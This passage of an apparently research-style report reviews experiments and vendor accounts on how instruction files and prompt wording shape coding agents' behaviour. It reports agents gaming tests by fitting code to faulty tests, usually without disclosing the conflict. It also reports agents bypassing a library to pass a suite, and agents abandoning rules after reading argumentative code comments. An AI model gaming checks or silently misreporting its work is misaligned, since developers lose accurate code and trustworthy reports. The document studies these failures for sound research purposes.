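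The effect was weaker on larger projects. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's violation rate was 66 per cent with a looser prompt and 54 per cent with the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55 to 50 per cent. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 end the task by flagging the problem for a human, its rate fell further, from 54 to 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because they also use accurate tests to work out what the code should do.

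Tests can also be faulty by accident. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an automatically generated test that typed into a web page before it was ready, so the input was lost. No ordinary user would have typed that fast, but the agent worked around the web framework's normal event handling to make the test pass.

### Seven newer models

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, applied the same idea to newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model attempted every task six times, under different kinds of pressure and with or without a warning that a human would review its changes.

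| Model | Broke the specification, of 120 runs | Of those, explained the conflict clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |

The last two models were added later and were not part of the registered plan. Two language models judged the explanations, so the figures in the final column are less certain than those for violations, which come from running the code.

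Ozer and Nti then added one sentence and ran all seven models again, for 280 runs. The sentence told the agent to put the specification ahead of any test that contradicted it, leave that test failing and explain the conflict. They followed it with the assurance that "Reporting such a conflict is an acceptable outcome." No model violated the specification in these runs. In the matching runs without the addition, the five models that had violated it did so 88 per cent of the time. This part was also exploratory, but a fall from 88 per cent to zero is far too large to be chance.

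Such a sentence may still be necessary with better models. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), 12 of 13 agents exploited a public score on at least one of 34 data tasks, and the more capable agents did so more often. The two Claude models in the newer experiment do not fit this trend, which suggests that training matters as well as capability.

### Conflicting instructions and knowing violations

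The original prompt in the newer experiment was arguably ambiguous. A developer who says that a task is accepted when all tests pass gives the agent a reason to pass them all, and in ordinary projects the test is sometimes right and the written description out of date. One agent, running on DeepSeek, reasoned that "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." It apparently took the ban on editing tests, which was meant to prevent tampering, as a reason to give the tests more authority.

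Dhuri's idempotency rule raised the same problem, but in that experiment Codex CLI showed no sign of knowing that its reading would break anything. Here, according to both judges, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97 per cent of the violations. It explained the conflict clearly in its report in only 30 per cent. An honest agent given two incompatible instructions might follow either, but it would mention the choice, as Kimi K3 usually did. The ambiguity can explain why agents fitted the code to the faulty test, but not why so many of them kept quiet about it. Their silence is better evidence of proxy optimisation than anything in Dhuri's experiment.

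### Adding pressure and relieving it

Instructions can push an agent towards passing tests by any means, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Neither version A of the 2025 prompt nor the test-first procedure clearly changed what the agents did. Ozer and Nti predicted that pressure would increase violations and that the warning about human review would reduce them. Both effects were in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a later exploratory analysis, they found that a history of repeated failure and criticism raised the violation rate from 68 to 86 per cent in the three registered models that had broken the specification, while a threat of shutdown made no difference.

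The evidence that instructions can reduce the problem is stronger. The instructions that worked told the agent which source to trust, what to do when the two sources disagreed, and that it was acceptable to leave the task unfinished. Nobody has tested these parts separately on the newer models. Permission to report a conflict may matter as much as knowing which source to trust, because an agent that believes it must finish has no good option when the sources disagree.

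A vaguer caution, to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", had mixed results. In some versions of their library experiment, Ma and colleagues let the agent run the 222 tests and see the names of those that failed, but not their code. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. Of the 12 runs with access to the suite, 11 passed at least 221 tests. But in 7 of those 11, the agent had written some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. The caution appeared to help Claude Opus 4.7, which kept the library in use in all three runs with it and in only one of three with a looser instruction. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both of the cautioned runs where it used the suite, and in all three runs with the looser instruction.

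Claude reached 222 with a working library several times, so GPT-5.5 didn't have to choose between passing the tests and building the library. In terms of the earlier toy example, it stopped looking before it found a patch that satisfied both. Stating which instruction takes priority wouldn't help, because the two didn't conflict. A check that the demonstration uses the library would probably help.

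The added sentence could also make agents dismiss tests that are right. The newer experiment can't show whether this happens, because all 20 of its tasks contained a faulty test. If a specification is vague, an agent might decide that a correct test contradicts it and leave a real bug unfixed. In the 2025 experiment, the four prompt versions made no significant difference on ordinary LiveCodeBench tasks, which is mildly reassuring.

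### Standing files and task prompts

Of these experiments, only the one by Ma and colleagues varied a standing instruction file. They changed AGENTS.md and kept the task description identical in all 18 runs. Alonso and colleagues put the test-first procedure in the prompt, and the other three teams also changed prompts.

Whether an instruction appears in a file or in the prompt may matter less than it seems, because Codex and Claude Code give both the same formal rank. Chen and colleagues used the same general wording for all 500 tasks, as a developer would in an instruction file. The sentence Xu and Wu added to an instruction file resembled the one Ozer and Nti put in the prompt, and it also had a large effect.

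But a request that says "make all the tests pass" could override a standing rule that puts the specification first. A standing rule applies to every task, including the many in which the tests are right, so any harm from it would add up. Its author usually can't foresee a particular conflict between the tests and the specification, whereas the researchers who wrote the successful prompts knew that every task contained one.

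A follow-up experiment could move the priority sentence from the prompt to AGENTS.md on the same 20 tasks. It would be cheap, since Ozer and Nti's 600 registered runs cost only $14.23. Adding 20 tasks with correct tests would show whether the sentence also makes agents ignore tests they should obey.

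## Insistent, brief and thrifty wording in commercial coding tools

Companies that sell coding tools often rewrite their agents' standing instructions, and some have described what happened when they changed a line. These accounts are self-reported and give few figures. Most concern system prompts, which resemble instruction files such as CLAUDE.md but apply to all of a vendor's users and rank above the developer's messages. A bad line in a system prompt may therefore do more damage than the same line in an instruction file.

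### Documentation for an unfamiliar version

The clearest case of an instruction file helping comes from Vercel, which makes the web framework Next.js. Next.js 16 added functions that were missing from the models' training data, so agents wrote incorrect code or used older patterns. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from early 2026, describes two remedies the company tried. One was a skill, a package of documents and tools that the agent can open when it decides it needs them. The other was an index of the documentation inside AGENTS.md, which is always in the prompt.

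| Documentation | Passed overall, % | Build, % | Lint, % | Test, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 84 | 95 | 63 |
| Skill | 53 | 84 | 89 | 58 |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79 | 95 | 100 | 84 |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

(Lint is an automatic check for common mistakes.)

In 56 per cent of cases, the agent did not open the skill. Vercel then added a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to explore the project before invoking the skill. After this change, the agent used the skill in more than 95 per cent of cases, and the pass rate rose from 53 to 79 per cent. With the index, the pass rate was 100 per cent.

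Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but every percentage in the table fits a set of 19. If that is right, the index gained nine tasks over no documentation and lost none, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). Its lead over the skill with an instruction is only four tasks (p = 0.125). Vercel also suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because the test score fell from 63 to 58 per cent, but that drop is only one task.

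The index lists the locations of the documentation files, and Vercel compressed it from 40 to 8 kilobytes without lowering the score. Vercel suggests that the index worked because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look something up. This can't be the whole explanation, since the agent still had to open the files. The index also came with an instruction to rely on the documentation over what the model had learned in training, and Vercel doesn't report testing the index or the instruction alone.

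The overviews that Gloaguen and colleagues tested probably repeated what agents could already find in the project. Vercel's index led to facts the model had never seen, and Vercel had chosen tasks that required them, so the gain on ordinary Next.js work is presumably smaller. The result holds for other agents, however. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* gives scores on 21 tasks from March 2026. AGENTS.md raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 71 to 100 per cent, GPT 5.4's from 86 to 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 57 to 86.

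Next.js now adds a block to AGENTS.md that warns the agent about differences from its training data and tells it to read the relevant guide before writing code. The framework still offers skills, but uses them to guide multi-step work.

### An order to open the skill

Vercel also tried different wordings of the instruction to use the skill. The goal was code that suited both the new version and the project, and invoking the skill was a proxy for it. When the instruction was "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, followed its patterns and missed the project's context. In a task about caching, it wrote the page correctly but left out necessary changes to a configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then invoke the skill, the agent wrote the page correctly and made the configuration changes.

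Vercel concludes that small changes in wording can have large effects. But the two instructions differ in both emphasis and the order of the steps, and the order seems the more likely cause. An agent that studies the documentation first may settle on a solution before it looks at the project. Vercel describes only this one task and gives no pass rate for the stricter wording, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the capital letters.

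### A word limit that lowered code quality

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a word limit had made Claude Code worse at programming. The company had wanted Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, to produce less text without losing quality. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. The word count was a proxy for leaving out what the user didn't need.

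Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss, and the line went live on 16 April. Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality, and as part of that work it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April and mentions no replacement. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change.

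The complaints are poor evidence against the word limit, because they began in early March and the line was live for only four days. Anthropic traced the other problems to a lower default setting for reasoning and to a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The case against the line therefore depends on the 3 per cent drop, for which Anthropic gives neither the name of the evaluation nor a margin of error. Anthropic also says the line made results worse in combination with other changes to the prompt. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a company measured worse results from a single line, and it counts as distortion under this report's definition.

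Anthropic doesn't explain how the limit lowered the score, but it says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Text between tool calls stays in the conversation, where the model can use it later. The limit may have removed working notes along with chatter. Its exception for tasks that need more detail covered only the final response.

Agents don't always do better by writing more. Cursor (2025) removed all instructions about communicating with the user mid-turn from its code editor's prompt for OpenAI's Codex models, which couldn't send ordinary messages until the turn ended. The final code improved as a result. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* still recommends a short request for concise answers, though without a word limit.

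### A warning against wasting tokens

At one point, Cursor's system prompt instructed Codex to preserve tokens and not be wasteful. The intended objective was presumably to finish the developer's task without needless expense, and low token use was the proxy. But the easiest way to save tokens is to stop working. Cursor noticed that the model had become less likely to attempt ambitious tasks or explore large projects. Sometimes it stopped and wrote, "I'm not supposed to waste tokens, and I don't think it's worth continuing".

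That message is good evidence of the cause, since the model cited the instruction as its reason for stopping. But Cursor gives no figures on how often this happened and doesn't say what replaced the line. Cursor attributes the behaviour to the system prompt's higher rank, so the same sentence in AGENTS.md, which ranks lower, might not stop the agent as easily.

Shorter command output can also be a poor proxy for the efficiency of a whole task. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a trial of a program that shortens the output of commands before the agent reads it. Individual outputs became shorter, but the agent reopened the original or ran the command again when something it needed was missing. The average task used more tokens and took longer, while the share of tasks completed held steady.

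### Other lines that companies changed

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes how Cursor revised an instruction telling the model to be thorough, and Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) discusses a rule about code comments. The table lists both, along with a rule from GitHub Copilot and a warning from Anthropic's guide to Opus 5.

| Instruction | Intended objective | Problem | How the company noticed | Replacement |
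|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" | Enough context for a good answer | GPT-5 searched repeatedly on small tasks when it already knew enough | Trials of GPT-5 | Gather more information if unsure that an edit is complete |
| Claude Code: write no comments by default | Fewer incorrect comments | Wrong for some complex code and for users who wanted documentation | Staff read records of their own sessions | Match the comments in the surrounding code |
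| Copilot: fixed lists governing which agents may run in parallel | Parallel work without conflicts | Independent agents ran one after another | Experiment with users | "Independent agents can run in parallel; consider side effects." |
| Code review: "only report high-severity issues" | Reviews free of trivial findings | Opus 5 may take the line literally and report less | Not stated | Report everything and filter it in a separate step |

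The first and third cases are overhead, since the agents worked less efficiently but the companies do not report worse code. The review instruction could cause distortion if the agent leaves out bugs the developer would have wanted to know about, even though a developer who counts only false alarms would see an improvement.

Copilot's rigid rule came from an attempt to save tokens. GitHub used an automatic process to shorten the prompt by about half, and this turned cautious advice about parallel work into a strict policy. GitHub's offline tests did not catch the change. After the experiment revealed it, GitHub wrote a test for parallel work before correcting the prompt. The final version saves about 1,300 tokens per turn, with no loss of quality that GitHub could detect.

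### What vendors advise

Most of the replacement lines describe a condition or a purpose and leave the amount to the model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also recommends giving the reason for a rule. In its example, telling the model that a speech program will read the response aloud and can't pronounce ellipses works better than just writing "NEVER use ellipses". A reason brings a rule closer to the intended objective, because the agent can work out where the rule stops making sense. Few developers give reasons, as Zarzycki's figures showed.

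Some of the sample prompts include direct warnings about proxies. In one, Anthropic writes that tests exist "to verify correctness, not to define the solution", and asks the model to report incorrect tests instead of working around them. The wording is close to that of the sentence that eliminated violations in Ozer and Nti's experiment. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells the model not to mistake fewer lines or dense one-liners for simplicity, the same failure as in the earlier example about short functions.

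The advice on prohibitions runs against the pattern that Zhang and colleagues reported. The developer Simon Willison's notes on Anthropic's Claude Code team include the claim that lists of things not to do can lower the quality of the latest models' work. In its guide, Anthropic likewise recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what to avoid, at least for formatting. Neither claim comes with data, and the evidence from Zhang and colleagues is also weak, so the question remains open.

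Vendors also recommend shorter prompts. Anthropic deleted more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". This suggests that most of the deleted text was redundant, but it doesn't show that the text did harm. The evaluations could also have missed a small loss, since the word limit had passed weeks of tests too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores in a sample of internal coding tests by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and cut costs by at least a third, though OpenAI calls the figures directional. Its advice on leaner prompts covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions, so the gain can't be credited to any one kind of wording.

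### Whether better instruction-following makes emphasis riskier

OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest that it does. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 warns that contradictory or vague instructions can harm that model more than others, because it uses reasoning tokens to try to reconcile them, while another model might pick one at random. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions and more sensitive to those in files such as AGENTS.md. Unclear or conflicting guidance may cause it to pause early, so OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files and stating which instructions take priority.

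Anthropic says Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models, so an instruction that got earlier models to use a neglected tool may make these models use it too often. It suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

None of these guides gives measurements, and the behaviour they describe has two possible causes. Newer models may give instructions more weight, which in the earlier toy example would make distortion more likely. Or they may already do what the instruction was meant to add. Suppose a task needs five searches, and an older model makes two unprompted and three more when given an emphatic instruction. A newer model that makes five unprompted would make eight with the same instruction, even if it is no more obedient.

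Cursor's instruction to be thorough fits the second explanation, since GPT-5 already gathered context thoroughly by default. So does the advice in Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 to delete old instructions about verification, since that model checks its own work unprompted and the extra instructions waste tokens without improving quality. If outdated instructions are the main cause, developers can solve much of the problem by deleting them. If newer models do give instructions more weight, the rules that are still useful also need more careful wording.

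Some of the evidence points the other way. Anthropic's word limit is the only instruction here with reported scores for two models, and the scores of Opus 4.6 and its successor both fell by 3 per cent. A more capable model may also be better at recognising when a rule doesn't apply. Anthropic found conflicting instructions about comments and documentation in its own sessions, and reports that Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, although it had to think more carefully first. Some capable models still need explicit prompting. Cursor found that giving Codex a tool for reading linter errors wasn't enough to make it use the tool, but that a clear instruction about when to call it, written without capitals or threats, helped significantly.

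An experiment could settle the question by giving an older and a newer model the same rule in plain and emphatic wording, then scoring their code with hidden tests. Emphasis would be riskier for the newer model if switching from plain to emphatic wording reduced the number of tasks it completed by more than it did for the older model. Testing both models without the rule as well would show how much of the behaviour each produces unprompted.

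## Rules that agents stop following

Current coding agents follow roughly four out of five of the rules they receive, and in most runs they break at least one. If an experiment finds that an instruction file has no effect, the agent may have ignored the rules being tested, so compliance is worth measuring.

### Passed, failed or not applicable

*Harness-IF*, the benchmark with 642 labelled rules, gives each rule one of three verdicts after a run. The agent passes if its messages, commands and files show that it did what the rule says, and fails if they show that it didn't. The rule is not applicable if the run offered no opportunity to follow or break it. Take the rule "update the changelog whenever you change the configuration". An agent that changes the configuration passes or fails depending on what it does with the changelog. An agent that never touches the configuration gets neither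 verdict, and the compliance rate leaves that run out:

compliance = passes / (passes + failures)

A program can check whether an agent followed some rules by searching for a pattern, inspecting the code's structure or running a command. Other rules, such as a request for a concise explanation, require judgement. In *Harness-IF*, a language model took part in about 87 per cent of the verdicts, with a majority vote over three attempts. When a different model judged a sample again, the two agreed on only 62 per cent of the 116 verdicts that the researchers could compare. The benchmark's compliance rates are therefore rough, and small differences between models mean little.

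One mistake can also cause many failures. An agent that never writes a required report breaks every rule about the report's format. *Harness-IF* keeps the most serious of these failures and marks the others as not applicable.

Leaving untriggered rules out of a compliance score is fair, but it lets an agent protect its score by avoiding the trigger. If a rule requires a changelog entry for every configuration change, an agent could skip a necessary configuration change and have perfect compliance but a worse patch. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also excludes untriggered rules, and it calls for later work on agents that strategically avoid triggering them.

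### How many rules agents follow

*Harness-IF* ran 12 models on 60 coding tasks, three times each. The models followed between 72.1 and 85.9 per cent of the applicable rules, but some of those rules required only what the agent would have done anyway. The researchers identified the rules that went against the models' default behaviour, partly by running tasks with the rule withheld and partly by their own judgement. The models followed between 66.1 and 78.6 per cent of these rules. Every model did worse on them than on the full set, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Among verdicts reached by a program without a language model, the gap was 13.1 points.

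The results give little support to the disputed idea that agents find prohibitions much harder to follow than requirements. Agents broke 20.8 per cent of the rules that forbade an action or set a maximum, and 23.8 per cent of those that required an action or set a minimum. The two groups contain different rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

Ding and colleagues tested eight models on 217 tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). Each task had a list of yes-or-no checks, 33 on average, covering the request, the instruction file and any other instructions given to the model. Three language models judged the results. On average, the agents passed 80 to 86 per cent of the checks on a task, but they passed every check on only 10 to 28 per cent of tasks.

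The second figure is low because one failed check is enough to exclude a run. It is still higher than the first figure alone would imply. If an agent had an independent 86 per cent chance of passing each of 33 checks, it would pass them all less than 1 per cent of the time. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks or checks. Even so, a developer with a long instruction file should expect most runs to break at least one instruction.

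### Files, system prompts and requests

Both benchmarks report compliance by where the instruction appears. In the table, the first column of figures comes from *Harness-IF*. The other two come from Ding and colleagues and show the lowest and highest of their eight models.

| Location of the instruction | 12 models, average % | Kilo, range % | Droid, range % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | 79.1 | 91.3–98.8 | 88.6–99.2 |
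| System prompt | 73.6 | 79.4–91.0 | 83.4–97.2 |
| Tool descriptions | 83.1 | 85.5–94.1 | 84.0–94.2 |
| Developer's request | 54.5 | 71.3–86.9 | 81.7–97.6 |

Agents followed instruction files more often than system prompts in both benchmarks, which is surprising because system prompts rank higher. But the rules in each place also differed. Ding and colleagues filled their system prompts with rules that agents were known to break, and all the rules that *Harness-IF* placed in the developer's request went against the models' defaults. The table therefore shows how well agents followed particular collections of rules, and moving a rule from one place to another might not change how often agents follow it.

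Direct conflicts between instructions are a better test of which ones agents prioritise, but the benchmarks disagree. In 32 further tasks, Ding and colleagues gave agents two incompatible instructions from different places. When the instruction file contradicted the developer's request, the models followed the file in only 4 to 33 per cent of cases. They also mostly followed the system prompt over the file. In a separate trial, *Harness-IF* tested nine models on four conflicts over style and found that they followed files, system prompts and requests about equally often. Both sets of conflicts are small and artificial, so neither gives a reliable ranking.

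### Rules that agents never open

An agent can also break a rule because it never read it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents obey open-source projects' policies on AI-written contributions. In the unaided runs, four agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 cases.

Quoting the rule to the agent sometimes helped. When reminded this way, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 followed a rule to disclose the use of AI 77 per cent of the time, and Codex with GPT-5.5 did so 76 per cent of the time. But no agent ever followed a rule to leave a certain step to a human, even when reminded, though there were only 9 or 10 usable runs per agent for that rule. The agents evidently had other reasons for breaking rules besides not knowing them. Training to finish tasks may make it especially hard for an agent to leave one unfinished.

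The harness puts AGENTS.md into the prompt automatically, but agents may not open the documents it points to. Vercel's agents left a skill unopened in more than half of cases.

### A comment at the start of every function

The best evidence on how a configuration file's layout affects compliance comes from a deliberately trivial rule. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function (a named block of code that does one job) with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. No agent would write this comment by chance, and it appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from runs without a configuration file. A program could check each function for the comment without a language model.

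McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript web projects. Most sessions used Sonnet 4.6, with 50 for each version of the file. The table shows the share of functions with the comment.

| What McMillan varied | Versions | Compliance, % |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | Top, one quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
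| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favoured no effect by roughly 10 to 1 and 19 to 1, respectively. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about six points. These results count against the common advice that a short file improves compliance, at least for files of 25 to 500 lines. They don't cover the very long files that some large projects keep.

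The contradicting rule banned comments inside functions but allowed documentation above them, so every function with the `// @tracked` comment broke it. The agent therefore broke the ban in at least 64 per cent of functions, and anyone who measured only the ban would have concluded that the agent ignored its instructions. McMillan doesn't explain why the agent favoured the first rule. That rule was more specific, came with a reason and was in CLAUDE.md, while the ban was in an imported file.

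The task affected compliance far more than the layout did. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 84.4 per cent of functions when it wrote a button and 71.3 per cent when it built an analytics page, but only 45.1 per cent when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changes to existing code, and the agent may have been less likely to treat a moved or lightly edited function as "modified". McMillan rightly declines to generalise from one such task.

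Compliance also varied by model and project. With the same file and task set, Opus 4.6, the more capable model, complied 54.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's rate fell to 56.7 per cent on the larger project. The newer Opus 4.7 reached 82.0 per cent when it wrote code, but it ran on a different version of Claude Code and sometimes asked a question instead of starting work, so its score isn't comparable with the others.

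### Compliance over a long session

McMillan also found that agents omitted the comment more often as they wrote more code. The odds of compliance (the chance that the agent follows the rule divided by the chance that it breaks it) fell on average by 5.6 per cent with each further function. At that rate, an agent that followed the rule 80 per cent of the time at first would follow it about 69 per cent of the time ten functions later.

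The actual decline was uneven. It was steepest on the analytics page, where the odds fell by about 17 per cent per function, and there was no overall decline on a task to add a login system. The table shows compliance for components, the reusable pieces of a web page, by when the agent wrote them.

| Task | Functions 1–3, % | Functions 4–15, % | Functions 16–23, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | 90 | 55 | 84 |
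| Sidebar | 66 | 35 | 24 |
| Analytics page | 98 | 66 | 14 |

In the sidebar and analytics tasks, compliance stayed high throughout in the files that define whole pages and layouts, so the agent can't simply have forgotten the rule. About two thirds of the sessions with a file had at least one omission, usually by the fourth function. After the first omission, the agent still added the comment 55 per cent of the time, whereas it never added one when the rule wasn't in its prompt.

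A more likely explanation is that the agent treats some functions as too minor to need the comment and writes more of these late in a session. It may also copy its own recent code, so one omission leads to others. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and did not control the order in which agents wrote functions, so the cause has not been established. Each session also consisted of a single request, whereas developers ordinarily send many. Over many requests, the harness may condense the conversation, which could remove the rule or bring it back to the agent's attention.

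Ding and colleagues report that the share of tasks on which the agent passed every check also fell over longer interactions for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. A longer run gives the agent more chances to break a rule, and harder tasks tend to take longer, so this share could fall even if compliance with each rule stayed constant. Listing the failed checks and asking the agent to try again raised the share by 7 to 17 percentage points, but more than half of the second attempts still broke at least one rule.

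*ContextEcho* (2026) followed 57 long sessions with Claude Code and Codex, including points before and after the harness condensed the conversation. It found that models drifted from their usual manner as assistants, and that a single intervention mostly restored it. The result suggests that reminders may also help agents follow rules late in a session, although a change of manner isn't the same as breaking a rule.

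### Code comments that argue against a rule

Text that an agent reads while it works can also persuade it to drop a rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule in AGENTS.md and filled the code with comments arguing against it. The harness, OpenCode, placed the file in the system prompt. Each run had 12 requests in random order, and each request made the agent choose between following the rule and breaking it.

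In one experiment, the rule told the agent to send user records to an analytics system without removing personal details, under an agreement that allowed this. The code contained comments saying that this harmed privacy, ranging from mild suggestions from colleagues to claims that auditors had found a critical violation. In the reverse experiment, the rule required anonymous records, and the comments were complaints about lost accuracy. The researchers also ran both versions without the comments. Two other pairs of experiments set security against convenience and against speed.

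The experiment used GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs per condition. A program searched the code for the required or forbidden pattern. Refusals counted as neither compliance nor violation.

GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to send personal details when there were no comments, but broke it almost every time when comments appealed to privacy. Haiku 4.5 also broke it much more often when it saw those comments. In the reversed experiment, where the rule protected privacy, both models almost always kept it. When the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks and the comments argued for the checks, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from zero at the first request to 100 per cent by the ninth. Haiku and Grok mostly kept that rule. GPT-5 mini and Haiku increasingly broke a rule to write passwords into the code when comments warned against doing so, but their behaviour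 changed little when the rule and comments were reversed.

Grok was the exception on privacy, sometimes dropping the rule that protected personal data in response to arguments in comments that the full data would be more useful. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily abandon rules that conflict with their strongly held values, and that these values differ between models.

Some violations may have been mistakes, because the program counted any missing password as a violation, even if the agent had forgotten it. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly broke the password rule even without hostile comments, but a language model asked to look for deliberate violations did not confirm these cases. All three models were small or fast, and the constraints were artificial.

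In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents gave an outdated instruction file more weight than the existing code. Here, by contrast, agents gave comments in the code more weight than a rule in the system prompt, which should have ranked even higher than an instruction file. An agent's priorities evidently depend on what the text says as well as where it appears.

The agent may also have been right to break these rules. A developer whose instruction file requires passwords in the source code may be glad if the agent refuses, and a comment about a recent audit could be good evidence that the file is out of date. In that case, higher compliance would have meant more distortion. But the agent couldn't verify the comments, and anyone able to edit the code could add similar ones to make it abandon a sensible rule.

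### How compliance affects a measured result

The earlier example about a ban on refactoring multiplied the change in the agent's behaviour by the effect of that change on success. The same calculation works for other rules. Let D be the difference in the success rate with and without the rule. Let c₁ be the share of runs in which the agent does what the rule says when the rule is present, and c₀ the share in which it does so anyway. If the rule affects success only by making some runs compliant that otherwise wouldn't have been, then

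D = (c₁ − c₀) × h

where h is the average change in success in the runs whose behaviour the rule changed. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients in a trial don't take the drug.

Suppose a rule lowers the success rate by 20 points whenever it changes the agent's behaviour. If the agent never behaves that way without the rule and follows it in 30 per cent of runs, the experiment will show a loss of only 6 points. Detecting that loss takes about eleven times as many runs as detecting the full 20 points, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. A small experiment would probably find no effect. If the team then switched to a model that reliably followed the rule, or enforced the rule with a hook, the full 20-point loss would appear.

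High compliance can be just as uninformative. If the agent follows a rule in 95 per cent of runs but would have done the same in 90 per cent without it, the rule changes only one run in twenty. Even a large benefit or harm in those runs would barely affect the average. A rule that changes behaviour in every run may still not improve the code, or may damage it, as Codex CLI's compulsory header did.

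The agent may have ignored some of the eleven rules that Zhang and colleagues labelled inert. It may already have been doing what others asked, or have followed them without any effect on the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by checking the traces.

Comparing runs that followed a rule with runs that didn't can mislead about the rule's effect, because agents may comply more on easy tasks, which they would have solved anyway. In McMillan's data, sessions with more `// @tracked` comments also passed slightly more tests, although a comment can't change what a program does. Once McMillan accounted for the task, the association was no longer detectable.

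The formula also treats each run as either compliant or not, but McMillan's agents often followed the rule in one function and broke it in the next. For some rules, partial compliance can be worse than following the rule every time or never. If an agent uses a new naming convention in half its functions and the old one in the rest, the next developer has to learn both.

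## Instruction files written or tuned by agents

Agents now write some of the instruction files they read. Sharma found instruction files in 52 of the 100 most-starred repositories on GitHub and examined all 2,573 commits (saved changes) to those files. Agents wrote at least 393 of the commits (15.3 per cent), including 101 in one project, garrytan/gstack. In the other projects, agents' share of commits rose from 6 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 22 per cent between 1 October and 27 November 2026.

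Sharma counted a commit as AI-written if it came from an agent's account or its message named an AI co-author. The true share is probably higher, because many developers don't declare AI help. But Claude Code adds a co-author line by default and some other tools don't, so part of the rise could come from projects switching to Claude Code. A commit by an agent may also just contain a rule that the developer dictated. At least one prominent project has instead removed its instructions, as OpenAI deleted the root AGENTS.md and all other local guidance for agents from its own Codex repository at the end of September 2026. Sharma gives no reason for the deletion.

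Some researchers leave the developer out altogether and have a program tune the file towards a score.

### How the tuning loop works

A typical loop has five steps:

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks with the current file.
2. The program collects the traces and results, especially the failures.
3. A language model reads them and proposes a change to the file, such as a new rule.
4. The agent attempts some tasks with the changed file, and the program keeps the change if the score goes up.
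5. The loop starts again with the new file, until the budget runs out.

The prompt optimiser GEPA works this way. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called ACE, which replaces the test in step 4 with a running record of each rule's usefulness. One model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries in the file helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the trace and works out what went right or wrong. The Curator turns these lessons into a few short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the file, each with an identifier and counters for how often it was helpful or harmful, and removes near-duplicates.

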